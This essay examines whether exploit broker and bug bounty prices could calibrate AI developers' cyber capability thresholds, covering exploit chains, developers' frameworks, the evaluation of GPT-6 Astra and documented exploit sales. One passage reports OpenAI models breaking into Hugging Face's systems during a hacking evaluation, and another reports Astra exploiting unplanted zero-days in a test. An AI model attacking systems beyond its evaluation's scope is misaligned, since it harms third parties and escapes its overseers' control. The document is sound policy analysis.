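# Using exploit broker and bug bounty prices to calibrate dangerous capability thresholds

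## Exploits, their buyers and AI capability thresholds

An exploit is working code that uses a flaw in software or hardware to gain access to a device or control over it. Governments buy exploits, mostly through brokers, to get into the phones and computers of people they want to watch. Software makers pay for reports of flaws, which they then fix. These buyers have put prices on much hacking work, and the highest prices run to millions of dollars.

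Several companies that build advanced AI models have committed to stronger safeguards once a model becomes good enough at hacking. They describe that level of skill in phrases like "hardened targets" and "high-value vulnerabilities", without giving a figure. Exploit prices might help supply one. A price anchor is a market price that a developer uses to choose, weight or set the level of such a commitment. A crude version would treat a model as dangerous once it could produce million-dollar exploits for a few thousand dollars. Whether that is sensible depends on what the prices reflect, which in turn depends on how exploits are developed and who wants them.

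### From a flaw to a working attack

Every exploit starts from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that could let someone break its security. For example, a programmer writing a web browser's code for reading image files might forget to check one of the sizes listed in each file. The mistake could cause no trouble for years because ordinary files list their sizes correctly. Even an attacker who notices it does not yet know whether it can be exploited, since many flaws turn out to be unreachable or harmless.

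Suppose a researcher builds an image file with a false size, and the browser crashes when it opens the file. The file is a proof of concept, which is code that shows a vulnerability is real by triggering it, usually with a crash, without giving an attacker control. The browser's maker can start on a fix with this file alone. An attacker can do little more with it than crash the browser, but now has good reason to keep working toward control.

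To turn the crash into an exploit, the attacker reworks the file so that the browser carries out instructions hidden in the file instead of crashing. This can take far more work than causing the crash did, because modern software contains defences designed to turn a takeover into a harmless crash. Even then, the attacker may be confined to the sandbox, a walled-off compartment where current browsers handle web pages, with little access to the rest of the machine. Escaping it takes another exploit, and perhaps one more against the kernel, the core of the operating system. A set of exploits that together defeat a target's successive defences is called an exploit chain, and only the full chain reaches the messages, files and microphone. The most prized chains against phones are "zero-click", meaning they work without the victim opening or tapping anything.

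Software with strong, layered defences of this kind, such as a current browser or phone, is a hardened target.

The difference between crashing a system and taking it over matters when measuring danger. OpenAI left finding vulnerabilities out of the lowest level of its first cyber risk scale, in the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It reasoned that the harm came less from finding a flaw than from building an exploit and using it on someone.

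What an exploit can do also changes over time. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, or an exploit for one. No fix exists, so even an owner who installs every update is exposed. Once the maker publishes a fix, the vulnerability is public and becomes an n-day, though many devices have not yet installed the fix. The time between a fix becoming public and devices installing it is the patch gap. An attacker with an n-day exploit relies on this gap. Comparing the software before and after the fix helps attackers by showing roughly where the flaw was.

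### Two kinds of buyer

One possible buyer for a researcher's finished zero-day chain is an exploit broker, a company that buys exploits and resells them, mostly to governments. The broker pays for secrecy as much as for code, because an exploit starts to lose value the day the software's maker learns of the flaw. In 2024, Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, was offering $5 million to $7 million for a zero-click chain against an iPhone.

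Software makers also pay for reports of vulnerabilities, through rewards called bug bounties, so that they can fix the flaws. In October 2025, Apple raised its top bounty to $2 million, before bonuses, for an exploit chain comparable to those that commercial spyware companies use.

Both of these figures are list prices, the maximum that a broker or bounty programme advertises. A realised price is what a buyer paid in a documented sale. Production cost is the cost of the labour and computing needed to make an exploit, including failed attempts. An AI model that hacks well lowers production cost directly, but it changes list and realised prices only if buyers and sellers react.

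### What the developers have committed to

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which the largest Western developers belong, compares ways of setting thresholds. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The probability and size of the harm matter most, but nobody can estimate them reliably. Ability is a compromise between the two, and most developers have settled on it for cyber risk.

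OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two such levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" or by running whole attacks autonomously against "reasonably hardened targets". A model is Critical if, equipped with tools but working without human help, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for them. A model is also Critical if, told only what goal to reach, it can plan and carry out a whole attack on "hardened targets" using new strategies.

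Both levels are meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model and during development for a Critical one. For Critical models, the 2025 text also called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified what safeguards would be good enough.

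Almost every important term in the Critical definition needs a measurable standard. "Hardened" is a matter of degree, because a browser with all its protections switched on is harder to break than the same browser with one missing, and the definition sets no minimum. "Critical systems" might mean power stations, since OpenAI's stated worry is about attackers "hacking military or industrial systems", along with OpenAI's own infrastructure. It might also mean any software that many people depend on. Taken literally, "all severity levels" would exclude a model that builds devastating exploits but none for trivial flaws. Presumably OpenAI means "up to and including the worst". The definition also gives no number for "many".

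The 2023 version came closer to a measurable threshold because it referred to the exploit market. A model reached High if it could develop, without human help, proofs of concept for "high-value exploits against hardened targets". (OpenAI used "proof of concept" loosely, to mean an early version of an exploit rather than a mere crash.) OpenAI described high-value exploits as generally scarce, aimed at hardened platforms and easy to put to use, and gave a zero-click exploit for Apple's iOS as its example. It contrasted these with weaker abilities that were "already cheaply available and fairly liquid on exploit markets", which would not remove any real bottleneck for attackers. OpenAI therefore treated the ability to develop expensive exploits, but not cheap ones, as dangerous, though it did not name a price.

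By April 2025, OpenAI had removed the phrase "high-value exploits" from its High threshold, and with it the reference to exploit markets. In 2023, the Critical threshold had required zero-day exploits "across all software projects", which no model could ever demonstrably achieve. The 2025 version requires them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is achievable, although someone has to judge when a model has done it. Cost remains in one part of the 2025 text. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that existing tools could not produce the same outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".

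Other developers' wording is no more exact, and one developer has no cyber threshold. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a single cyber level, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by giving attackers enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

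Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the exception. As of January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still listed an Anthropic threshold for "the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", such as by discovering new zero-day exploit chains. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, and the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has four thresholds, none of them for hacking. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one concerns the automation of research. The company describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety and deals with the thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents, so the lack of a hacking threshold doesn't imply that it has stopped caring about cyber risk.

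Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases its thresholds on how far a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. The earlier version, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it, named cyber outcomes, including the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders could find and patch them. The current framework also has a band for "moderate or lower risk", and Meta has placed at least one model in it, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*.

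Amazon's threshold comes closest to mentioning a price. According to the Frontier Model Forum's January table, Amazon would act on a model that helps "a moderately skilled actor" find "new, high-value vulnerabilities", but the threshold doesn't specify how high the value must be. The Forum notes that developers across the industry must use their own judgement about what counts as "significant" help, and that they have little agreement on what a well-protected target looks like.

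### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold to a real model in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached High at most.

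OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, which is a lower standard of proof than showing that it had. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began automatically monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, 2026, estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's largest planned training run was also on hold at that point, though Astra was not the only reason. Other OpenAI models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. A threshold that triggers too early therefore burdens the developer, apart from any harm caused by triggering too late.

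OpenAI confirmed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, gives the fullest account of the evidence. Some of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. They cover different stages of an attack, from finding a flaw to taking over the target. In SEC-bench Pro, a model must find vulnerabilities in browser code and demonstrate them with a proof of concept. ExploitGym covers the next stage. In each of its 869 challenges, the model receives a known vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and scores only if it runs its own code on the target. Astra did better on ExploitGym than Sol and used less computation. It also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits for n-days, but OpenAI suspected that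 Astra had seen some of the answers in training. The company therefore assembled 20 newer vulnerabilities that had become public only after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

For four other tests OpenAI gives scores for both models:

| Test | What the model has to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
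|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws, all but one of them zero-days, in software resembling parts of OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack scenario at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

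The last two belong to Irregular, an outside security company that tested Astra for OpenAI. Irregular also estimated that, at equal prices per unit of text, each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol.

The newer model scored much higher than the older one, but the scores do not show that it is Critical, because no score on any of the tests corresponds to that threshold. To judge whether it had reached the threshold, OpenAI relied on its own experts, who had Astra work on real, widely deployed software in a laboratory. The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra received a goal, the source code, some standard tools and web access, and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants.

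In 29 hours, Astra found several zero-days in a browser and built an exploit chain that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. The experts then established that the tested build lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the chain to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In at most 12 hours, Astra also produced a kernel exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's two accounts of this second result differ slightly. On September 1 the company described several vulnerabilities combined into a chain, but according to the system card, Astra found several and used only one. Looking up the market price of such an exploit would require knowing whether it used one vulnerability or several.

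The final decision on cybersecurity relied less on numbers than OpenAI's assessment of biological risk in the same document. Each biological test has an "indicative threshold", such as 31 percent on a set of virology questions, which was taken from the scores of 36 human virologists. The cybersecurity results have no such thresholds. People had to judge that the first browser build was too weak to count, that the second was hardened enough, and that the exploits covered "many" critical systems, although the two systems OpenAI describes in detail are a browser and a kernel. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the capability threshold replaces "critical systems" with "well-protected systems", which describes a browser more accurately.

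Irregular's results show that whether Astra met the first Critical condition depends on what "hardened" means. Its testers saw Astra exploit zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, one of which let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used system. Yet they recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. Irregular's and OpenAI's findings can both be true, because they tested different things and may have defined "hardened" differently. But someone who had only Irregular's results, and who read "hardened" as "fully hardened", could reasonably have concluded that Astra did not meet the condition.

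## The argument for setting thresholds by price

A market price might settle disagreements like the one over Astra. Suppose an exploit for a browser's official release sells for $1 million, while one for a build with one protection missing sells for $50,000. Buyers have then valued the difference in dollars, and a developer could use that figure in its threshold instead of the word "hardened". The idea of measuring security in money predates the AI thresholds by about twenty years.

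### Measuring software by the cost of breaking it

Stuart Schechter, a researcher at Harvard, argued in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002) that software makers had little reason to spend money on security because buyers could not tell secure products from insecure ones. He proposed rating each product by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. Cryptographers already reasoned this way. If nobody can break a system for less than $1,000, it is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who only wants money, provided the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

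Nobody can directly observe what it costs to break a product, but a company can bound that cost by offering rewards. If it offers $10,000 for an exploit in a rival's product and someone delivers one, the rival's product costs at most $10,000 to break, since a criminal could have bought the same exploit for that price. For its own product, the company pays for each new vulnerability reported and fixes it. Once the reports stop, it can claim that breaking the product costs at least the reward.

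Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, illustrated the scheme with an imaginary company whose reward grows until someone claims it, then drops back. After 32 days without a report, the reward stands at $1,018, and the company advertises the figure. Ozment admitted that this sum is tiny compared with the value of everything customers store on a popular product. The figure was mainly useful for comparison with rival products.

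The scheme needs an unusual market in which anyone can sell anonymously, so that a middleman who buys an exploit cheaply elsewhere can hand it in for the full reward. The company must buy every valid report at the stated price and fix every flaw. When it buys exploits for a rival's product, a trusted third party must confirm that the exploits work and that the company paid what it says it did.

Under Schechter's scheme, an unclaimed $5 million reward would be good evidence that a phone costs at least that much to break. An exploit broker's $5 million offer is weaker evidence, because outsiders can't tell whether anyone has claimed it. The broker also wants the flaws to stay unfixed. Bug bounties are closer to Schechter's scheme, because the software maker fixes the flaws it pays for.

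Rainer Böhme, another researcher in the economics of security, compared several designs for vulnerability markets in 2005 and 2006. The summary of Böhme's talk *Vulnerability markets*, given at the 22C3 hacker congress in Berlin, called the existing market "neither structured nor liquid", meaning that trades followed no standard form and were too rare to give a dependable price. One alternative was the exploit derivative, a contract that pays, say, €100 on a fixed date if a working exploit exists by then for a precisely specified version of a program. Traders can buy and sell the contract without handling the exploit. If it trades at €10, they think the chance of a working exploit by that date is roughly 10 percent.

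Böhme found exploit derivatives and cyber-insurance acceptable, according to extracts in the Financial Cryptography blog post *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006). Derivatives had the advantage of giving timely information, while insurance was costly to arrange. But a derivative needs many traders, exact terms and a referee whom both sides trust. It also gives the probability of a break rather than its cost. The exploit prices quoted today come from neither derivatives nor insurance.

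### From rating software to rating models

A price anchor uses prices to rate the attacker, whereas Schechter used them to rate software. If skilled people need $1 million worth of effort to break a certain phone, a model that breaks it on its own has done $1 million worth of skilled work.

One argument for setting thresholds by price is that brokers and software makers lose money if they misjudge what an exploit is worth, whereas a developer grading its own model may prefer a particular answer. Prices also put exploits for phones, browsers and databases on one scale, which the tests of Astra did not. Outsiders can read a broker's price list or a bounty page without the developer's permission. Prices can also adjust as defences improve. When a phone maker adds a protection, an exploit for the phone should become more expensive, while a fixed set of test problems only gets easier for each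 new model.

People already judge AI systems by the price of the exploits they write. David Brumley of Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, did so when presenting results from ExploitBench, which tests models on n-days in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. Anthropic's model Mythos, with occasional human hints, reached the highest level of control on 21 of 41 vulnerabilities. Brumley said Google could pay up to $10,000 for an exploit of this kind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026). He also warned that success against Chrome did not imply the same success against other targets, such as a web application.

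The website Live in the Future made a bolder comparison. It compared a cost of $300 to $1,000 per zero-day for Mythos with broker offers of $3 million to $7 million, and concluded that costs had fallen by a factor of 3,000 to 23,000. That calculation divides a list price by a production cost, and the two figures are for different products, because the broker is offering to pay for a complete, reliable and secret exploit chain. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, AISLE, which sells AI security tools, used broker prices to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. It pointed out that the top offer had risen from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million, and inferred that finding vulnerabilities was not becoming a cheap commodity. Broker prices have been used to argue for both conclusions, so anyone who bases a threshold on them needs to state their assumptions.

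### How close developers have come

No developer or researcher appears to have proposed a threshold set in exploit prices. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the cyber thresholds of companies that had signed the safety commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. None of these thresholds includes an exploit price, though two refer to costs.

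Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* used price in its zero-day scenario. A model met the scenario if it could find and exploit flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, and do so for "significantly less than cost of services on black market" and/or in a short time. Meta gave no black-market price, and because of the "and/or", a fast enough model would have qualified at any cost. Meta announced a replacement for the framework on April 8 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

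The other came from Magic, a smaller AI developer, whose 2024 policy treated a model as critical if it cut an expert attacker's cost of discovering new zero-days, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by at least a factor of ten. A model was also critical if it gave a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Both criteria concern production costs. To apply the tenfold rule, Magic would need to know what discovery cost before the model arrived, and sale prices are a reliable guide to that only if they follow costs closely.

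### Four premises

A developer that used exploit prices to decide when a model is dangerous would be relying on four claims:

1. Published prices are close to the prices that buyers really pay.
2. The price that buyers pay reflects how hard the exploit is to make.
3. Price still reflects difficulty once capable AI is available.
4. Price also tracks what attackers gain from the exploit and the harm that follows.

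One reason to trust published prices is that a broker who routinely paid much less than it advertised would get a bad reputation among the few people able to supply it. But sellers may have trouble comparing what they were paid, because talking is risky in this trade. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, wrote in *Economics of Vulnerabilities* (2006) that legal threats and uncertainty would probably distort a vulnerability market so much that it would be "hard to take price data from", though he thought this might be correctable.

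Price should rise with difficulty, because sellers will not keep making exploits for less than they cost, failed attempts included, and easy exploits attract more sellers, who push the price down. Consistent with this, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, report that prices have risen as phones and browsers became harder to break. But they warn against inferring cost from price. In their model, price depends on the exploit's usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity, whether the buyer gets it exclusively, the legal risk, and whether there is a cheaper way to the same end. Production cost limits how many exploits reach the market, but does not set the price by itself. A government that could read a target's messages by stealing a password would have little reason to pay $1 million for an exploit that gave the same access, however hard it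 was to make.

Schechter's definition of the cost to break, the lowest cost for *anyone*, creates a problem when AI is capable. Once attackers can use a model that breaks a phone for $5,000, the phone's cost to break is at most $5,000, even if it was $1 million the month before. A price that adjusts to this will be accurate, but it will no longer show that the model has an ability that used to be rare. A price anchor therefore has to use prices from before such models were available.

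It is also unclear how quickly prices would fall. Pesoli and colleagues expect AI to make some stages of the work much cheaper, such as reading unfamiliar code and identifying possible vulnerabilities. They do not think this means a finished exploit chain will sell for the cost of running the model.

The claim about harm is the most ambitious. In its favour, a government that pays $5 million for an exploit presumably expects it to be worth at least that much, and products that many people rely on attract more buyers. But the buyer's gain can be far smaller than the victims' loss. Schechter's $1,000 system was safe only from a thief who couldn't reuse the attack, and an exploit for a popular browser can work against millions of people.

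*Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005), from Schechter's own research group, distinguishes a program's security strength from the security risk of running it. It measures strength by the expected cost of finding a vulnerability in the program. Risk depends on other factors, including the number of adversaries and their incentives. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same distinction using a picture of attackers climbing ladders to reach gates. The height of a gate represents how hard an outcome is to achieve, not how bad it is.

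An early case shows that price and harm can diverge. In December 2005, two or three Russian hacker groups were selling an exploit for a flaw in how Windows displayed certain images. They charged $4,000, according to a Kaspersky Labs analyst whose account Financial Cryptography passed on. The groups sold it to anyone with the money, exploits soon turned up on thousands of websites, and Microsoft had to issue a fix outside its normal schedule. A secret exploit sold to one careful government might have cost far more and hurt far fewer people. The low price may have contributed to the damage, since more criminals could afford a copy.

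If price does not track harm, a price anchor can measure only ability. That would suit OpenAI's thresholds, which describe what a model can do, better than Google's threshold, which refers to the additional harm expected. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes that all developers convert their cyber thresholds into expected harm. It multiplies the number of attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the loss from each success, then compares the totals with and without AI. The result is also in dollars, but it measures victims' losses, and exploit prices are not among the inputs.

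### A $1 million exploit, used three ways

The number of these claims a developer needs depends on how it will use the price. One possible test is whether a model can make, unaided, an exploit that sells for $1 million.

The developer could use the $1 million threshold only to choose which targets to test. The broker Crowdfense's 2024 offers, as Pesoli and colleagues list them, were above $1 million for iPhones, Android phones, Chrome, Safari, WhatsApp and iMessage, so testers would try the model on those six. Rough prices are enough for this, since all six would still qualify if Crowdfense paid half of what it advertises. It also matters little whether a Chrome exploit is expensive because it is hard to make or because many buyers want one, since either is a good reason to test Chrome. Nor does it matter much if AI has since pushed the prices down. The danger is that the list omits important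 targets. None of the six is an industrial control system, and attacks on industrial systems are among the things OpenAI fears. The developer can reasonably use prices to add targets to a test, but a low or missing price is a poor reason to drop one.

A developer could also use prices to weight a test score. Suppose one model makes twenty exploits worth $20,000 each, and another makes a single exploit worth $1 million. The first model wins by twenty to one if the developer counts successes, but the second wins by $1 million to $400,000 if the developer adds up prices. This weighting requires the ratios between prices to be right. If every list price is double the real one, the comparison doesn't change, but if brokers exaggerate only their most famous offers, the second model's lead could disappear at real prices. The prices must also reflect whatever the score is meant to measure, which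 is difficulty for a test of skill and harm for a test of danger.

AI could distort the weights by making some kinds of exploit easy and leaving others hard. The developer could avoid this by using prices from a fixed date, so that the score would measure how hard the work was for people at that time. It could also drop dollar weights. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses 40 real vulnerabilities from bounty programmes as one of its measures of AI ability, but ranks the tasks by difficulty and uses the hardest one a model solves to represent its overall skill.

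The most demanding use of prices is to set the cut-off itself, so that a model counts as dangerous once it can make an exploit that sells for $1 million. This requires all four claims to hold, and the prices themselves must be right, as well as their order and ratios. If AI drove the price of that exploit down to $200,000, a later model with the same skill would fall below the threshold just when more attackers could afford the exploit. Using prices from a fixed date would prevent this, but someone would have to estimate the price of exploits for phones released after that date.

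The developer would also have to explain why it set the threshold at $1 million rather than $100,000 or $10 million, which it can't do without some link between price and harm. It would need a limit on spending, because a model that uses $3 million of computing to make a $1 million exploit saves an attacker no money. Since the developer could hardly put the exploit up for sale to find out its price, its experts would have to match it to an entry on a broker's list and judge whether it was reliable and stealthy enough to earn that price. The developer would then have to choose between the prices brokers list and the prices they pay, because an exploit listed at $1 million but bought for $600,000 would meet the threshold only by its list price.

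## Broker price lists and what sellers are paid

Brokers advertise their offers, but sale prices usually become public only when someone leaks emails, goes to court or talks to a reporter. The few sales revealed this way are the only check on whether advertised prices are close to what sellers are paid.

### What brokers have advertised

On November 18, 2015, the American company Zerodium became the first exploit broker to publish a detailed price list. Its chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, joked that "the first rule of [the] 0days biz is to never discuss prices publicly," according to Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*. The list offered $500,000 for an exploit chain that took over an iPhone remotely, and a temporary promotion doubled that to $1 million. Within a year, Zerodium had raised its standing offer to $1.5 million.

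*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) follows these offers over time. It is a compilation of about 150 prices from brokers' lists, leaks, court records and the press. AI research agents gathered much of it, and it has mistakes (it dates one well-known sentencing four months too early), so its figures deserve some caution. It records these offers for the three targets that people quote most:

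| Broker and date | iPhone | Android | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium, November 2015 | $500,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Zerodium, 2019 | $2 million | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| Crowdfense, 2019 | up to $3 million | up to $3 million | up to $1.5 million |
| Operation Zero, September 2023 | up to $20 million | up to $20 million | none recorded |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | $5–7 million | up to $5 million | up to $3 million |

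The latest Zerodium offers in the compilation date from September 2019. Crowdfense's highest offer in 2024 was $9 million, for a zero-click chain that takes over a phone through a text message.

The most famous figure, $20 million, comes from Operation Zero, a broker founded in St. Petersburg in 2021. It announced the offer on X on September 26, 2023, and said the exploits were for a "non-NATO country", as the newsletter Zero Day reported in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). According to the compilation, its founder, Sergey Zelenyuk, had cut the offer to $2.5 million by August 2025. If that is right, the $20 million was probably partly publicity, or a particular customer had stopped asking, since it is hard to believe that phones had become eight times easier to break in two years.

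Published offers have mostly gone up. *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (Dellago, Simpson and Woods, 2022) measured a rise of about 44 percent a year, according to the compilation's summary. At that rate offers double roughly every two years, so a list price is hard to interpret without its date.

### The conditions behind a top price

The largest figures are for complete exploit chains that meet many requirements. Pesoli and colleagues name the main ones: the attack should work remotely, require no action from the victim, escape the sandbox, stay on the device, run reliably on the versions the buyer cares about and be hard to detect.

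Operation Zero's offers for Telegram, the messaging app, show how much some of these requirements affect the price. In March 2025 it offered up to $500,000 for an exploit that needed one click from the victim, up to $1.5 million for one that needed no click, and up to $4 million for a full chain, eight times the one-click offer.

Buyers also pay for exclusivity, the seller's promise not to sell the exploit to anyone else. In 2024 a seller on a criminal forum asked about $30,000 for an exploit against Fortinet's firewall software, or about $60,000 for an exclusive sale. These are asking prices, and perhaps nobody paid them. Halcyon's *Russian Operation Zero (OpZero) Specializes in Acquiring Zero-Day Exploits* describes exclusive purchases of fully functional exploits as the centre of Operation Zero's business.

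Sellers often have to keep working on an exploit after the sale, because a software update can break it even if the software's maker hasn't noticed the flaw. *What Is a Bug Worth?* calls an exploit that its seller can't maintain "a depreciating asset on a timer", and credits the idea to Mark Dowd, a co-founder of the exploit company Azimuth. Nobody knows at the time of sale how long an exploit will last. RAND's 2017 study of zero-days, which Pesoli and colleagues cite, found that they can survive for years. But a particular one might stop working next week. Buyers therefore spread out their payments, which makes it harder to determine an exploit's price.

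### Sales with a known price

In the 2007 paper *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, security researcher Charlie Miller described an early sale of a Linux zero-day to the US government. As *Confirmed Historical Prices* retells it, one agency offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. No broker published prices at the time, so the sale can't be compared with a price list. It does show how uncertain the price of a single exploit can be, since Miller might have reported a price of $10,000 if he had spoken only to the first agency.

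In 2012 a broker known as the Grugq sold an iPhone exploit to an American government contractor for $250,000 and kept 15 percent, which left the developer with $212,500. Forbes reported the sale alongside a chart that put iPhone exploits at $100,000 to $250,000. The sale price matches the top of that range, but this is weak evidence that the chart is accurate, since Forbes may well have got both from the same people.

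Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold spyware to governments and bought some of the exploits it needed. Its emails leaked in 2015, and they offer the best chance to compare a price list with real sales. The researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich used them to reconstruct the company's purchases. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian developer, sold it three exploits for Adobe's Flash plug-in for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000, and remained free to sell them to others. Hacking Team paid half of the $45,000 up front and the rest in two monthly instalments, so that it could stop paying if Adobe fixed the flaw.

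Hacking Team made these and some other purchases between 2013 and 2015, not long before Zerodium's first list appeared. Both sets of figures are in the compilation:

| Exploit | What Hacking Team paid | Zerodium's offer, November 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | $39,000–$45,000 | $80,000 |
| Adobe Reader | $80,500 | $80,000 |
| Windows, to gain full control from an ordinary account | $95,000 | $50,000 |

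Zerodium's list price was about twice what Hacking Team paid for Flash exploits, almost the same for Adobe Reader, and about half for Windows. Toropov's Flash exploits were cheaper partly because Hacking Team did not get them exclusively, and Zerodium also wanted a sandbox escape. Hacking Team bought the Reader and Windows exploits from brokers, whose prices presumably included a profit, whereas Zerodium's list gave what a broker would pay a researcher. Both brokers had wanted more at first, $100,000 for the Reader exploit and $150,000 for the Windows one. Even so, the comparison does not support the common assumption that a price list simply exaggerates real prices.

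The FBI's most famous purchase also cost more than the list price. In March 2016 it paid Azimuth $900,000 for a way into the iPhone 5C of Syed Rizwan Farook, the San Bernardino terrorist. The Washington Post revealed the seller in 2021. At the time of the sale, Zerodium was offering $500,000 for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. The FBI paid nearly twice as much for something that did less, since it already had the phone and only needed to get past the passcode. But the FBI wanted that particular phone opened and, unlike Zerodium, did not need to resell the exploit at a profit.

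### What Peter Williams sold and what he received

Peter Williams's sales to Operation Zero are the best documented, because US prosecutors charged him over them. Williams worked for Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its allies. He became its general manager in 2024. According to *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, he stole at least eight exploit components between April 2022 and August 2025. His contracts with the Russian broker were worth up to $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million. He pleaded guilty on October 29, 2025, and received the 87-month sentence on February 24, 2026.

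Dividing $1.3 million by eight gives $162,500 per exploit, about 1/123 of Operation Zero's $20 million offer. The two figures are prices for different things, so the gap between them is much less informative than the compilation claims when it calls it "the single most important data point in modern pricing analysis".

The $20 million price was for a complete exploit chain against a phone, but Williams sold components. Prosecutors have never said which products the eight items targeted, and Trenchant sold both multi-part tools and individual parts, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Some of the items may have been only one link in a chain, such as a sandbox escape without the exploit needed to get into the browser first. Williams's lawyer told the court that Williams had chosen the tools "least likely to create harm". If so, they may have been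 worth less than Trenchant's best work.

The $1.3 million is also not what the broker had agreed to pay. Each contract promised some money early on and more if the exploit kept working or Williams updated it. Zero Day gives the terms of three of them from the court's Statement of Offense, the document that sets out what Williams admitted:

- In April 2022, about $240,000 for the first item.
- In December 2023, $2 million for another.
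- In June 2025, $500,000 for the last one, with $300,000 due at first and two later payments of $100,000.

These add up to $2.74 million. If the total was about $4 million, the other five contracts averaged roughly $250,000 each, and all eight averaged about $500,000. That is three times the average based on the money received.

The $2 million contract comes closest to directly testing a broker's price list. The Statement of Offense describes the sum as "consistent with a public bug bounty" that the broker had advertised that September, though the "bug bounty" was really a broker's offer. This match is only weak evidence that Operation Zero paid its advertised prices if, as Zero Day reports, the September offers ran from $200,000 to $20 million, because all three known contracts would fit in that range. The compilation instead treats $200,000 as the broker's maximum before the increase, which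 would mean that Williams's first contract was for more than the broker was advertising at the time.

Operation Zero did not pay the $2 million in full either. Williams had already received the first $300,000 for the June 2025 item. If the $1.3 million was all Williams was paid, then Williams had received at most $1 million of the $2 million when he confessed, 20 months after signing. The rest presumably depended on the exploit continuing to work. The price of the same sale could therefore be recorded as $2 million or as $1 million or less.

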